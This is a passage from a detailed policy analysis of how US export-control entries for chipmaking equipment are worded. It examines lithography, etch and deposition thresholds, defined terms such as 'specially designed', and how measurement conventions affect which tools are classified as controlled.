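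Solving the formula for aperture shows that a 193 nm machine reaches the 45 nm limit at 0.25 × 193 ÷ 45, or 1.07. A lens in air cannot exceed 1.0, so the condition separates immersion machines from dry ones. An official can check whether a scanner meets the condition while it is still in its crate, and the owner can't change the result with a new recipe.

Etching and deposition have formulas too, but the formulas don't limit the machine, because the operator chooses how long an etch lasts and how many cycles build up a film. The etch rate depends on the gases, the plasma, the temperature, the material and the width of the hole, and it can drift as residue builds up on the chamber walls. Nobody can work out an etch tool's selectivity, or the narrowest hole a deposition tool can fill, from a pair of figures on a nameplate. The drafter has to specify either the result, which someone must then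 test, or features that usually accompany it.

### What the lithography numbers mean in a factory

Even lithography's measures have drawn criticism. In autumn 2023, a contributor to *Litho World & Commerce* with decades in the chip industry, writing as Graphien, argued that US drafters had misunderstood both resolution and overlay, the error in placing one printed pattern on top of another.

Lithography engineers start with the feature they need to print and calculate k, which indicates how difficult the print will be. The lowest k they can use on an immersion scanner is about 0.27, which gives a resolution of 38 nm. The drafters instead fixed k and used it to calculate a resolution that, in Graphien's view, describes no real machine. An earlier version of the entry, reproduced in Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, set k at 0.35, which left immersion scanners outside the 2022 control.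 At that value, a 193 nm machine would have needed an aperture of 1.50 to meet the 45 nm limit, and no lens working through water can reach that. Graphien would drop the formula and limit the size of the lens.

Graphien is right about how engineers use k, but a control only has to sort machines, and a factor of 0.25 separates immersion scanners from dry ones. With k fixed, the 45 nm limit already restricts the lens on any machine that uses 193 nm light. Graphien's wording would have made the earlier mistake obvious, because any lithographer would notice that a lens limit of 1.50 looks wrong, while a factor of 0.35 doesn't stand out.

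The objection about overlay is harder to answer. The US text uses "dedicated chuck overlay", which is measured with the same machine printing both layers. Scanners that meet the resolution condition are in the first tier if this overlay is 1.50 nm or less, and in the second if it is above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. Factories normally let a wafer pass through any scanner in a matched set, which nearly doubles the error, according to Graphien. A drafter who expects factories to work this way will greatly underestimate how useful a scanner just outside the limit is.

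A determined buyer can keep the few most demanding layers on one scanner. This is less risky than it sounds, because scanners made by ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market, are available more than 97% of the time. The buyer can also take more alignment measurements, or strip off a badly placed resist pattern and print it again. These methods cost capacity: if a factory reprints 30% of its layers, it needs about 30% more scanners. Graphien concludes that ASML's 1980Di, which the Dutch rules of 2023 left uncontrolled, did not stop China from making 7 nm chips. (The same article suggests that a factor of 0.25 would ban every immersion scanner if governments enforced it. Under the present US text a scanner must also meet the overlay condition, so one with an overlay above 2.40 nm falls outside both tiers.)

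Etch and deposition results have the same weakness, because a factory can often get a straighter hole or a more even film by running a slower recipe or cleaning the chamber more often. A parameter based on results from normal production therefore underestimates what a buyer who cares little about cost can do with the tool.

### "Designed for" and "designed or modified"

To compare the linking phrases, suppose a company sells an isotropic dry-etch tool to 28 nm factories for clearing residue. With a gas mixture the company doesn't offer, the tool would also very selectively remove silicon germanium from between silicon sheets.

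"Designed for" ordinarily refers to the purpose for which the maker developed the tool. The evidence is in design documents, brochures and sales records, most of which the maker holds. If the entry covered "equipment designed for removing silicon germanium selectively", the company would have a good case that its residue tool is not covered. The phrase protects ordinary commerce, but it also favors makers that describe their products cautiously.

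"Designed or modified" adds machines altered for the purpose after the original design. The residue tool would stay outside the control until the company or a refurbisher adapted it to the new etch. The eCFR uses "designed or modified" in the paragraphs on isotropic dry etching and on anisotropic tools with pulsed power, but only "designed for" in the paragraph on etching through-silicon vias. Read literally, that paragraph may not cover a machine adapted to the job after it was built.

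The position of "designed for" in the sentence also affects which tools a paragraph covers. Paragraph 3B001.c.1.a covers equipment "designed or modified for isotropic dry etching" and *having* a selectivity of at least 100:1. The stated purpose is only isotropic dry etching, which the residue tool does, so the paragraph covers the tool if it reaches that selectivity, even if the company sells it for clearing residue. Many deposition paragraphs instead put the whole result in the purpose, as in equipment "designed for" using ALD to fill a narrow channel with tungsten below a certain temperature. The maker of a general-purpose deposition tool can argue that it never designed the machine for that job. A drafter who wants to cover tools sold for other work should attach "designed for" to the broad function and put the demanding number after "having".

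### "Specially designed"

The regulatory definition of "specially designed", in force since October 2013, applies wherever a control entry uses the phrase. BIS sets out two ways to meet it. Any item qualifies if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for matching or exceeding the performance levels, characteristics or functions in the entry. A part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software also qualifies if it is for use in or with a listed item.

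BIS uses a garage-door opener to illustrate "peculiarly responsible". One entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage-door opener sends a signal that could trigger a charge, but its range is short and its encoding is simple, so it isn't specially designed for that purpose. A device would be specially designed if it were developed with a longer range, encoding that resists interference and signals specific to blasting caps. Those properties have a direct causal connection to the controlled function, and the connection is central or special.

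For a complete machine, only the first test in the definition of "specially designed" applies, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014). The phrase is rare in the etch and deposition paragraphs, but 3B001.d.20 uses it for PVD tools with electromagnets that deposit tungsten into holes. If a company developed the magnets in such a tool to steer metal ions into deep holes, and the magnets get tungsten to the bottom, selling the tool for another metal probably won't keep it outside the definition. BIS notes that different products may share the properties in question. If the tool can fill a hole with tungsten only when the owner runs it in some extreme way, the company can argue that its machine resembles the garage-door opener.

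This makes "specially designed" less dependent on the seller's intentions than it sounds. But the test is causal, and a customs officer can't establish causation by inspecting a machine. The exporter needs engineers to explain which property produces the result and where that property came from.

For parts, the second test covers almost anything made for use in a listed tool, but six exclusions then exempt some of it. One exempts screws, washers, springs, wire and similar items, whatever the machine. Another exempts a part if an equivalent part is used in a product that is or was in production and is either unlisted or in an entry with only anti-terrorism controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that the part's original purpose is irrelevant to this exclusion. In its example, a maker reshapes an aircraft fuel pump to fit a military aircraft, and the pump remains equivalent as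 long as nothing else, such as the fuel flow, changes.

This exclusion matters for chipmaking tools because old and new machines share many parts. The 3B001 heading covers specially designed components, while 3B991 has only anti-terrorism controls. If a toolmaker fits the same chuck to a 3B991 etcher that is in production, the chuck is not specially designed for the 3B001 machine. A chuck used only on 3B001 and 3B993 tools does not qualify for the exclusion, because 3B993 also has regional-stability controls. A new version of the first chuck with better temperature control would not qualify either, since its performance would no longer match that of the chuck on the 3B991 etcher.

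Three other exclusions depend on what the developer knew or intended, such as whether the part was meant for general use. The exporter must prove this with documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans, patent applications or contracts. A company that has lost these documents can't use the exclusions.

### "Capable of", "enabling" and "largest"

A "capable of" test would cover the residue tool whatever its maker intended. BIS defines the phrase only for entries that come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among governments to limit the spread of missiles. In those entries, an item only has to be suitable for a purpose, even if nobody configured, modified or specified it for that use. Any memory circuit built to military specifications is "capable of" working in a guidance system. That definition does not govern chipmaking tools, but the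 phrase's ordinary meaning is close to it.

"Capable of" closes the gap that "designed for" leaves, but makes it less certain which tools are controlled. When researchers used a new gas mixture to etch silicon nitride selectively in an old type of plasma tool, they changed what every similar tool was arguably capable of. Under a "capable of" entry for that etch, machines already on sale could have become controlled because of a published recipe. An exporter can show what a tool does with its maker's recipes, but can't prove that no better recipe exists.

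BIS uses "capable of" freely in 3B991, where controlling too many tools does little harm, but hardly at all in the first-tier etch and deposition paragraphs. One exception is the note to 3B001.d.6. The paragraph covers ALD equipment "designed for" depositing a barrier or liner only on chosen surfaces, but the note includes equipment "capable of" depositing a barrier this way. If a tool can do this but was developed for something else, its maker can cite the paragraph to argue that the tool is not controlled, and BIS can cite the note to argue that it is.

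"Enabling" is looser still, because a machine can enable a result that other machines complete. A tool that deposits the mask, a lithography machine and an etcher all enable a deep memory hole. BIS narrows the word by pairing it with a function. Paragraph 3B993.c.1 covers equipment that is designed or modified for anisotropic etching of dielectrics *and* enables the fabrication of deep, narrow holes, among other conditions. The first condition excludes deposition tools but not an etcher sold for shallow holes. If that etcher could also make the deep ones, its maker would struggle to argue that it doesn't enable them.

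The word "largest" determines which measurement counts. Suppose the residue tool reaches selectivities of 20:1, 60:1 and 130:1 with three different recipes. Without the word, the company could report 20:1 and say that it sold the tool with that recipe. The isotropic etch paragraph refers to a "largest" selectivity, so the relevant figure is 130:1. But the word doesn't specify whose recipes count, so a company that has tried only the first two may honestly believe that its largest selectivity is 60:1.

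"Largest" selects the etch tool's best performance, but a similar word can select the worst when smaller numbers are better. The lithography paragraph refers to a "maximum" overlay of 1.50 nm or less. A scanner that measures 1.3, 1.4 and 1.6 nm in three tests has a maximum of 1.6 nm, so its worst result takes it out of the first tier. The wording in 3B991 is stranger because one of its lithography conditions is a machine-to-machine overlay "no better than" 0.3 micrometres, which, read literally, describes the less accurate machines.

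A drafter who wants a control to depend on paper evidence rather than intention or capability can write "rated". BIS does this for certain cryogenic coolers, which it controls if they are "rated to provide" a given cooling power at a given temperature. The published rating then settles the classification quickly, but a toolmaker can publish a lower rating for a machine that performs just as well.

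### Stating how to take the measurement

A measured parameter means little unless the entry specifies the sample, the place and the method of measurement. Selectivity, for example, depends on the film tested. Silicon germanium usually etches faster as its germanium content rises, so the same tool might reach 120:1 on a film with 30% germanium and only 40:1 on one with 15%. A technical note in the eCFR therefore requires a germanium concentration of at least 30%. The note does not specify other conditions, such as the temperature or whether the test uses flat films or a real stack of sheets, which the gas must enter from the side.

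Other entries are more thorough. BIS defines the stiffness-to-weight ratio of certain materials at 23 °C and 50% relative humidity, with a tolerance for each. It refers to a numbered international standard for the positioning accuracy of machine tools. An entry on pulse generators specifies the electrical load into which the device must deliver its voltage and defines the pulse's transition time as the time it takes to go between 10% and 90% of its height. Two laboratories that follow such instructions should get nearly the same result for the same device.

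Measurements in a chipmaking tool can depend on where they are taken. The wafer and the chamber around it may be at different temperatures, so when BIS revised its epitaxy paragraph in 2024, it specified that the temperature limit applies to the chamber. Many deposition paragraphs use the wafer's temperature instead. A hole's width also depends on where it is measured, because holes often taper. A hole 3,000 nm deep, 100 nm wide at the top and 60 nm wide at the bottom has an aspect ratio of 30:1 using the top width and 50:1 using the bottom width. Two second-tier etch paragraphs specify that the width limit applies at the top surface, but not which width to use for the aspect ratio.

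3B001.c.1.c sets a 300-millisecond limit on the switching time of the fast gas valve, but none of the notes to the etch paragraphs defines switching time. Suppose a valve takes 250 milliseconds to raise the gas flow from 10% to 90%, and 340 milliseconds to go from receiving its command to reaching full flow. The valve meets the condition under the first measure but not the second. Two companies could therefore buy the same valve, fit it to similar etchers and classify their machines differently.

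## Writing the etch entries

BIS describes etch equipment in eight paragraphs, five in the first-tier list and three in the second. Four specify results on the wafer, three specify features of the machine, and 3B993.c.1 specifies both. The table gives their conditions as they stood in the eCFR on 12 August 2026.

| Paragraph | Kind of etch | Conditions | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B001.c.1.a | Isotropic dry | Largest silicon germanium-to-silicon selectivity of 100:1 or more | Gate-all-around transistors |
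| 3B001.c.2 | Wet | The same selectivity | Gate-all-around transistors |
| 3B001.c.1.c | Anisotropic dry | Pulsed radio-frequency output; gas valve under 300 milliseconds; chuck with 20 or more temperature elements | Fins, gates and contacts |
| 3B993.c.3 | Anisotropic dry | Pulsed radio-frequency output; gas valve under 500 milliseconds; chuck with 10 or more temperature elements | The same steps, on less capable tools |
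| 3B993.c.1 | Anisotropic, in dielectrics | Aspect ratio above 30:1; opening under 100 nm; pulsed radio-frequency output; gas valve under 300 milliseconds | Deep, narrow holes |
| 3B993.c.2 | Anisotropic, in dielectrics | Aspect ratio above 30:1; opening under 40 nm | DRAM capacitors |
| 3B001.c.4 | Through-silicon via | Over 7 micrometres a minute; depth non-uniformity of 2% or less; aspect ratio of 10:1 or more | Stacked memory and other advanced packaging |
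| 3B001.c.3 | Anisotropic dry, for via reveal | Two or more independent radio-frequency sources and gas sources; compensation for uneven wafer thickness; detection of the moment the vias appear | Exposing the buried ends of vias |

### Removing silicon germanium from between silicon sheets

The two silicon germanium etches used to make a gate-all-around transistor differ in depth. The etch for the inner spacers cuts only 5 to 10 nm into each layer, according to *A Study of Selectively Digital Etching Silicon-Germanium with Nitric and Hydrofluoric Acids* (2020). A later etch removes the rest to free the silicon sheets. Both must etch sideways, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gives this as the reason for controlling isotropic dry-etch tools in its September 2024 rule, *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions*.

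The 100:1 threshold limits how much silicon the etch destroys along the way. Suppose the etchant has to remove 30 nm of silicon germanium to clear the space under a sheet. The silicon lost is then:

- at 100:1, 30 ÷ 100 = 0.3 nm
- at 50:1, 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6 nm

Atoms in a silicon crystal lie in layers about 0.14 nm apart, so the 100:1 tool strips about two atomic layers and the 50:1 tool more than four. A sheet loses this much from both its top and bottom, so one that starts 5 nm thick is 4.4 nm at its thinnest point with the 100:1 tool and 3.8 nm with the 50:1 tool. The loss is greatest near the edges, where the etchant arrives first, so the sheet also tapers.

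The inner-spacer cut can tolerate much lower selectivity. Removing 5 nm at 50:1 also removes 0.1 nm of silicon, which is less than one atomic layer. A tool below the threshold may therefore be selective enough for spacers but not for freeing the channels. Since a factory needs both steps, it may be enough to control only the tools that can free the channels.

The order of the two materials in the ratio matters. According to *Strain selectivity of SiGe wet chemical etchants* (2008), potassium hydroxide removes silicon about 100 times faster than silicon germanium with 20% germanium. The selectivity of silicon to silicon germanium is therefore about 100:1, but BIS defines the ratio with silicon germanium first, which makes it about 1:100, far below the threshold.

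Published results show how much the figure depends on the test. In *Feature Comparison and Process Optimization of Multiple Dry Etching Techniques*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared three dry methods at Fudan University on stacks whose silicon germanium layers contained 25% germanium. An inductively coupled plasma gave between 3:1 and 15:1, depending on the layer. A remote plasma, which makes radicals in a separate chamber and filters out the ions, gave between 13:1 and 21:1. Chlorine trifluoride gas with no plasma gave about 27:1 in the first comparison and about 56:1 after the researchers tuned the cleaning, temperature and pressure.

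The remote-plasma and gas results came from the same machine, with its plasma on for the first and off for the second. Because 3B001.c.1.a uses the "largest" selectivity, the gas result is the one to use for that machine. The paragraph doesn't require a plasma, and a note to 3B001.c includes "non-sequential" reactions alongside radicals and ions, so a gas-only tool can meet it.

In the Fudan results, silicon germanium etched at 0.09 nm per second at 5 °C, 0.51 at 25 °C and 0.43 at 35 °C, while the silicon rate hardly changed. If the silicon rate was constant, a selectivity of 57:1 at 25 °C would fall to about 10:1 at 5 °C.

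Selectivity can be higher or lower on a patterned wafer than on a flat one. The gas etch at Fudan reached only 8:1 on flat films, far less than in the stacks, though some of the gap may be because the flat silicon was polycrystalline. Sun and colleagues found the reverse in 2024 with nitrogen trifluoride, as selectivity fell from 25.7:1 on a flat wafer to 11.1:1 in a stack. When they ran eight etch cycles instead of five, selectivity in the stack rose to 19.6:1, because the cut deepened from about 5 nm to 8.8 nm while the silicon loss barely changed, from 0.44 to 0.45 nm. A company that measures selectivity after a long etch can therefore report nearly twice the figure of one that uses the same recipe but stops early.

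The choice of gas also affects selectivity. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Etching of Multi-Stacked Epitaxial Si1-xGex on Si*, found that carbon tetrafluoride was more selective when they mixed it with nitrogen than with oxygen.

Near the threshold, small measurement errors can greatly change the calculated selectivity. At 100:1, a 30 nm etch removes 0.3 nm of silicon, so a measurement error of 0.1 nm either way could put the result anywhere from 75:1 to 150:1. Wang and colleagues warn that their scanning electron microscope was too coarse for final figures, and they used a transmission electron microscope for those. Some of the apparent improvement from 27:1 to 56:1 may therefore come from the change of instrument.

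The only variable BIS specifies is composition, at 30% germanium or more. This matches the material that *Study of Selective Dry Etching Effects of 15-Cycle Si0.7Ge0.3/Si Multilayer Structure* gives for both the spacer cut and the channel release. But "greater than or equal to 30%" sets no maximum, so it literally allows a test on a film with 50% germanium, where a tool that reaches 70:1 at 30% might pass 100:1. The formula BIS adds in brackets, Si0.70Ge0.30, suggests exactly 30%. A drafter who wanted a repeatable figure would fix the composition, the temperature, the layer thicknesses and the depth of the cut.

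On this evidence, 100:1 is still hard to reach. In 2026 a university group with 300 mm wafers reached a little over half that figure. It used slightly less germanium than the official test requires, and its machine would probably do better at the required 30%. Toolmakers' best figures may be much higher, since Wang and colleagues note that no manufacturing details for these transistors are public. Higher figures would not weaken the control, which covers every tool above 100:1. The greater risk is that a chipmaker decides a tool at 60:1 or 80:1 is good enough.

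Because the recipe contributes so much, BIS controls it separately. Entry 3E905 covers technology for making gate-all-around transistors and expressly includes "process recipes", which it defines as the conditions and parameters for a particular process step. The entry does not apply to tool qualification or maintenance.

Paragraph 3B001.c.2 applies the same threshold to wet tools, where selectivity depends almost entirely on the liquid. *A Study of Selectively Digital Etching Silicon-Germanium with Nitric and Hydrofluoric Acids* describes a process that oxidises a thin layer of the film with nitric acid, then dissolves the oxide in a hydrofluoric acid solution. The oxidation is self-limiting, so the number of cycles sets the depth. Many machines that can apply two acids in turn and rinse between them could presumably run a process like this. Paragraph c.2 covers equipment "designed for wet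 chemical processing and having" the required selectivity. It could cover a lot of ordinary wet equipment if selectivity with any liquid a factory might use counts, but could exclude capable machines if only the liquids the maker recommends count.

BIS controls dry etch tools more broadly than wet ones. The dry paragraph has a worldwide licence requirement, with a presumption of approval for a group of mostly allied countries and a presumption of denial for China, while the wet paragraph applies only to Macau and Country Group D:5. One possible reason is that surface tension in a drying liquid can pull delicate structures together, which makes liquids less suited to this work. BIS mentions this problem in explaining its control on wafer cleaners that dry with carbon dioxide.

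### Directional etching defined by hardware

For FinFETs, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies mainly on 3B001.c.1.c. In September 2024, BIS listed the steps it meant to control, including shaping taller and straighter fins, etching contacts and closely spaced vias, and patterning and removing the placeholder gate. These steps matter at 7 nm as well as at newer nodes, and most differ only in degree from steps on older production lines. 3B001.c.1.c therefore describes the machine by three of its parts instead of by the result it produces.

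The pulsed source switches the plasma or the bias on and off, often thousands of times a second. In a narrow trench, electrons tend to strike the upper walls while ions reach the floor. The floor becomes positively charged and deflects later ions into the walls. During each pause, some of this charge drains away, by-products escape and fresh radicals enter. BIS requires "at least one pulsed RF output" but sets no minimum frequency, so this is the easiest of the three conditions to meet.

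Fast valves matter most when the etch alternates between gases. *Atomic layer etching of SiO2 using sequential SF6 gas and Ar plasma* (2024) describes one such process. Sulphur hexafluoride gas prepares the surface of a silicon dioxide film, and an argon plasma then removes a very thin layer. The researchers used it to etch pillars and holes directionally. The tool has to flush the chamber between steps, because if the reactive gas is still there when the plasma starts, the etch becomes continuous and the operator loses control over each layer.

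Suppose each cycle needs four gas changes, two to admit gases and two to flush them out. With valves that take 300 milliseconds, switching takes 1.2 seconds a cycle, or 2 minutes over 100 cycles. At 500 milliseconds, it takes 2 seconds a cycle, or 3 minutes 20 seconds over 100 cycles. On these figures, the slower valve mainly slows production. It may also blur the boundary between steps, which could matter more for the finest features.

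The chuck evens out the etch across the wafer. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. If 20 elements divide it equally, each controls the temperature of a patch of about 3,500 square millimetres, the area of a square 59 mm on a side. With 10 elements, the square is 84 mm on a side. More elements let the operator correct smaller patches where the plasma is stronger or the incoming film is thicker. If the width of a fin changes by 0.5 nm per °C, a patch that is 2 °C too warm changes the width of its fins by 1 nm.

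The second-tier version, 3B993.c.3, keeps the pulsed output, raises the valve limit from 300 to 500 milliseconds and lowers the number of elements from 20 to 10. A tool that meets these conditions but misses even one first-tier condition falls into the second tier. An etcher with a 250-millisecond valve and 12 elements is in 3B993.c.3, and so is one with a 400-millisecond valve and 24 elements. A tool with 8 elements meets neither paragraph, however fast its valve is. BIS describes 3B993.c.3 as an expansion of the first-tier control but doesn't explain why it chose 500 and 10.

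Paragraph 3B001.c.1.c does not specify a material, feature size or wafer diameter. A tool with the three parts is in the first tier whether its owner etches fins for processors or structures for pressure sensors. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) determined that, with limited exceptions, the tools it added in October 2023 were used only to make logic chips that have non-planar transistors or are made at 16/14 nm or below. Because the control is based on parts, that finding holds only until toolmakers fit the same parts to machines for older production lines.

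A pulsed source no longer distinguishes the most advanced tools, since Lam's Kiyo F had one by 2015 and Lam has since introduced a much faster drive system. Better performance doesn't exempt newer tools from the control, because none of the three conditions has an upper limit. But the control now distinguishes advanced tools from mature ones mainly by the valve and the chuck.

A change in the kind of pulse could make it unclear whether 3B001.c.1.c covers a tool. Applied Materials' Sym3 Z uses pulsed voltage where earlier models used radio-frequency pulses. A note to the entry includes etching with "pulsed voltage on electrodes modified plasma", which suggests that BIS wanted to cover such designs. But c.1.c.1 still requires a pulsed radio-frequency output. If a tool pulsed only a direct voltage and ran its radio-frequency supply continuously, the note would suggest that it is controlled,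 but it would not meet the requirement in c.1.c.1.

### Deep holes in insulating films

Two second-tier paragraphs cover tools that etch deep, narrow holes in dielectrics, the insulating materials such as silicon dioxide and silicon nitride. Both require an aspect ratio above 30:1. Multiplying the ratio by the width of the opening gives the depth at each limit:

- 3B993.c.1, openings under 100 nm: 30 × 100 = 3,000 nm, or 3 micrometres
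- 3B993.c.2, openings under 40 nm: 30 × 40 = 1,200 nm, or 1.2 micrometres

Neither paragraph sets a minimum depth. A hole 20 nm wide exceeds 30:1 once it is deeper than 600 nm.

Paragraph c.1 adds the pulsed output and the 300-millisecond valve but has no condition on the chuck. BIS moved this paragraph from the first-tier list in December 2024. It explains the paragraph in nearly the same words it used for 3B001.c.1.c, as a control on tools that produce the vertical edges gate-all-around transistors need. The text fits memory production better, since 3D NAND makers commonly etch through stacks of alternating silicon dioxide and silicon nitride layers.

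In a hypothetical 128-layer NAND chip, each memory layer and its insulator are together 50 nm thick, so the stack is 6,400 nm tall. A hole 100 nm wide through the full stack has an aspect ratio of 64:1. But makers can build the stack in two halves and etch each half separately, so that each hole is 3,200 nm deep and has an aspect ratio of 32:1. With these dimensions, a threshold of 30:1 would narrowly cover a tool that makes 128-layer chips in two halves, while a threshold of 60:1 would cover only tools that can etch the full stack at once.

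For NAND, the 30:1 threshold is far below the frontier, which has reached 100:1 or more. It is closer to the minimum for a useful tool than to the best performance available, and it probably also covers equipment for older NAND. That matters less in the second tier than it would in the first.

Paragraph c.2 has a narrower target, the etching of DRAM capacitors. Each DRAM cell stores its bit as charge in a capacitor, which makers form by etching a deep hole in a dielectric and lining it with conducting and insulating films. The charge it can hold depends on the area of the lining. For a round hole, the wall area is four times the aspect ratio multiplied by the area of the opening, so a 30:1 hole has 4 × 30 = 120 times as much wall area as the flat surface it occupies.

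The aspect ratio has to rise quickly as cells shrink. A hole 40 nm wide and 1,200 nm deep has about 151,000 square nanometres of wall. If the next generation only has room for a 30 nm hole, the hole must be 1,600 nm deep to keep the same wall area, and the aspect ratio rises from 30:1 to 53:1. A better insulator can reduce the depth needed, which is why BIS also controls some tools that deposit one.

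The 40 nm limit comes from the size of a DRAM cell. BIS says holes this narrow are necessary for a capacitor to fit inside a single advanced cell. A square cell at the regulatory limit is about 51 nm on a side, so a 40 nm hole leaves about 11 nm for the wall between neighbours. Real cells aren't usually square, but the calculation shows that 40 nm is about the right size.

Paragraph c.2 has no hardware conditions, so it covers a tool that makes these holes with a continuous plasma and slow valves. It covers only tools "designed for" this work, whereas c.1 also covers modified tools. An etcher built for holes 60 nm wide, with a slow valve and a simple chuck, would fall outside both paragraphs.

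The two dielectric paragraphs also overlap with the first tier. Because 3B001.c.1.c doesn't name a material, it covers a dielectric etcher that has the pulsed source, the fast valve and a chuck with 20 elements. Two machines that etch identical memory holes can therefore face very different licence requirements when only one of them has that chuck.

### Vias through the silicon

Through-silicon vias connect the dies in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that supplies data to AI processors. Paragraph 3B001.c.4 covers equipment that etches the holes for these vias. Many tools do this with the Bosch process, which alternates a gas that etches silicon with one that deposits a protective coating on the walls. *Current-Confined Formation of a Buried Ge/Si Free Surface for Defect Filtering* (2026) describes a version that etches with sulphur hexafluoride and protects the walls with octafluorocyclobutane.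 The researchers were shaping small germanium structures for a laboratory experiment, so deep silicon etchers have uses outside memory. The paragraph does not cover all such etchers because it is limited to equipment "designed for Through Silicon Via (TSV) etch".

A via 5 micrometres wide and 50 micrometres deep has an aspect ratio of 10:1, which meets the condition. Etching it at 7 micrometres a minute takes about 7.1 minutes. The paragraph requires a rate greater than 7, so a covered tool takes less time. A via of the same depth but 10 micrometres wide has an aspect ratio of only 5:1. BIS believes that a 10:1 ratio distinguishes vias in advanced packaging from those in legacy processes, but it cites no data to support this.

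The etch rate depends on where in the hole it is measured. Etching slows as a hole gets deeper relative to its width, because reactants and by-products have further to travel. *Fabrication, characterization and mechanical loading of Si/SiGe membranes for spin qubit devices* (2025) reports this effect even in a wet etch of silicon and compares it to the slowing in plasma etching. Suppose a tool etches the top half of the 50-micrometre via at 9 micrometres a minute and the bottom half at 5. The whole via takes 2.8 + 5.0 = 7.8 minutes, an average of 6.4 micrometres a minute. The tool passes if the maker measures the rate near the surface, but fails if the maker averages it over the whole via.

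The uniformity condition has a similar gap, because 3B001.c.4 doesn't specify how to calculate the percentage. If vias across a wafer average 50 micrometres deep and range from 49 to 51, dividing the full range by the average gives 4%, while dividing half the range gives 2%. Engineers use both conventions, and others based on the standard deviation. The entry also doesn't specify whether a tool has to meet all three conditions with the same recipe. A machine might exceed 7 micrometres a minute on wide vias but reach 10:1 only on narrow ones, which it etches more slowly.

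Although the paragraph is in the first-tier list, BIS reviews applications case by case if no end-use or end-user control applies.

After the etch, the factory lines the vias and fills them with metal. Their far ends are still buried in the wafer, so the factory grinds the back of the wafer until only a thin layer of silicon covers them. The reveal etch in 3B001.c.3 removes that layer and leaves the ends protruding slightly. Grinding is uneven, so the etch tool has to correct for it.

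Suppose grinding leaves the wafer between 54 and 56 micrometres thick, and the vias vary from 49 to 51 micrometres as before. To expose the shortest via by 1 micrometre at the thickest spot, the tool has to remove 8 micrometres. If it removes 8 everywhere, the longest via at the thinnest spot sticks out by 5 micrometres. If it removes only 6 at the thin spot, that via sticks out by 3. The remaining 2-micrometre difference in via exposure comes from the via etch, which is one reason the uniformity condition in c.4 matters.

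BIS calls this compensation "process uniformity tuning" and requires it in c.3, together with a sensor that detects when the vias appear. An exporter can check for both from a parts list and a software manual, but neither has a numerical threshold, so a tool that corrects 0.1 micrometres of unevenness meets the wording as fully as one that corrects 5 micrometres. Because c.3 covers only dry etching, it leaves out machines that expose the vias by polishing or wet etching.

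## Writing the deposition entries

The two lists have 22 paragraphs on deposition, 18 in 3B001.d and four in 3B993.d, and eight on etching. One reason is that no single measure of quality applies to every deposition tool. The aspect ratios in the eCFR run from 1:1, in a paragraph on insulators between wires, to 200:1, in one on memory capacitors. A sputtering tool that gets tungsten into 3:1 holes is advanced, because sputtering fills holes poorly, but almost any ALD tool can coat a 3:1 hole. The limit on dielectric constant is a maximum in one paragraph on wiring insulators (below 3.0) and a minimum in the one on capacitors (above 40). The drafter therefore has to specify which film the tool makes, by what method and often for which part of the chip.

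Paragraph 3B991.b.1.i, in the residual list, uses a general description instead. It covers CVD equipment for oxides, nitrides, metals or polysilicon that operates below 100,000 pascals. That is just under atmospheric pressure, so almost any CVD chamber with a vacuum pump meets the condition. A note then exempts "low pressure" CVD systems without giving a pressure. The paragraph gives no way to tell a 28 nm tool from a 3 nm one.

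The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) once controlled deposition tools under 3B001.d, but released them as the technology advanced and foreign makers began to sell it. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added new entries to the empty paragraph, on the ground that contacts and the lowest wires now limit transistor performance. About two-thirds of the first-tier paragraphs concern metal films. The table groups all 22 by what they mainly describe.

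| Main form of description | First-tier paragraphs | Second-tier paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| A material or way of growing it, with no number | d.1, d.2, d.6, d.12 | |
| A sequence of steps | d.3, d.4 | |
| Film properties or the size of the space to fill | d.5, d.7, d.10, d.14, d.15, d.17 | d.1, d.2, d.3 |
| The film's function in a transistor | d.8 | |
| The precursor and process conditions | d.13, d.18, d.19 | d.4 |
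| A feature of the machine | d.9, d.20 | |

### Materials named without a number

Paragraph 3B001.d.1 covers equipment designed for electroplating or electroless plating of cobalt, and specifies no thickness, width or temperature. Electroplating uses an electric current to deposit metal from a liquid bath, while electroless plating uses a chemical reaction. The 2022 version mentioned only electroplating. The Bureau of Industry and Security added electroless plating after a commenter pointed out that it could also perform the selective cobalt step. A note limits the paragraph to equipment that processes semiconductor wafers, which excludes lines that plate machine parts.

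A material's name can be enough when older chips have little reason to use it. Cobalt conducts worse than copper in bulk, with a resistivity of about 6.2 microhm-centimetres against 1.7. But an electron travels about 40 nm between collisions in copper and only about 10 nm in cobalt, so the walls of a narrow wire disturb the current less in cobalt. Copper also needs a thicker liner to keep it from spreading into the insulator. For a square trench whose walls scatter electrons at random, a standard approximation is:

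effective resistivity = bulk resistivity × (1 + 0.75 × distance between collisions ÷ width of metal) ÷ share of the trench that is metal

Suppose copper needs a 2 nm liner on every side and cobalt a 1 nm liner. In microhm-centimetres, the results are:

- in a trench 40 nm wide, 3.8 for copper and 8.2 for cobalt
- in a trench 10 nm wide, 28 for copper and 19 for cobalt

A factory making wide wires would therefore lose performance by choosing cobalt. The calculation leaves out collisions at the boundaries between metal grains, which raise both figures. BIS instead bases the control on cobalt's use as a barrier that stops copper from diffusing. The paragraph covers both uses because it doesn't specify the cobalt's purpose.

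The name is weak because it describes the bath more than the machine. A plating tool is essentially a tank, a wafer holder and, for electroplating, a power supply. Copper-plating tools on mature lines have all of these. The customer's choice of liquid determines which metal the tool deposits, so only the words "designed for" keep ordinary copper-plating tools outside the control.

Tungsten needed a narrower description. The October 2022 text covered CVD equipment "capable of" filling a hole with cobalt or tungsten from the bottom up, leaving no void or seam wider than 3 nm. A commenter said that factories had used tungsten CVD at 90 nm and larger nodes for more than two decades. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security kept cobalt fill in 3B001.d.2 but limited the tungsten control to "selective bottom-up" deposition. It also removed "capable of" because the phrase could cover tools that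 make older logic chips.

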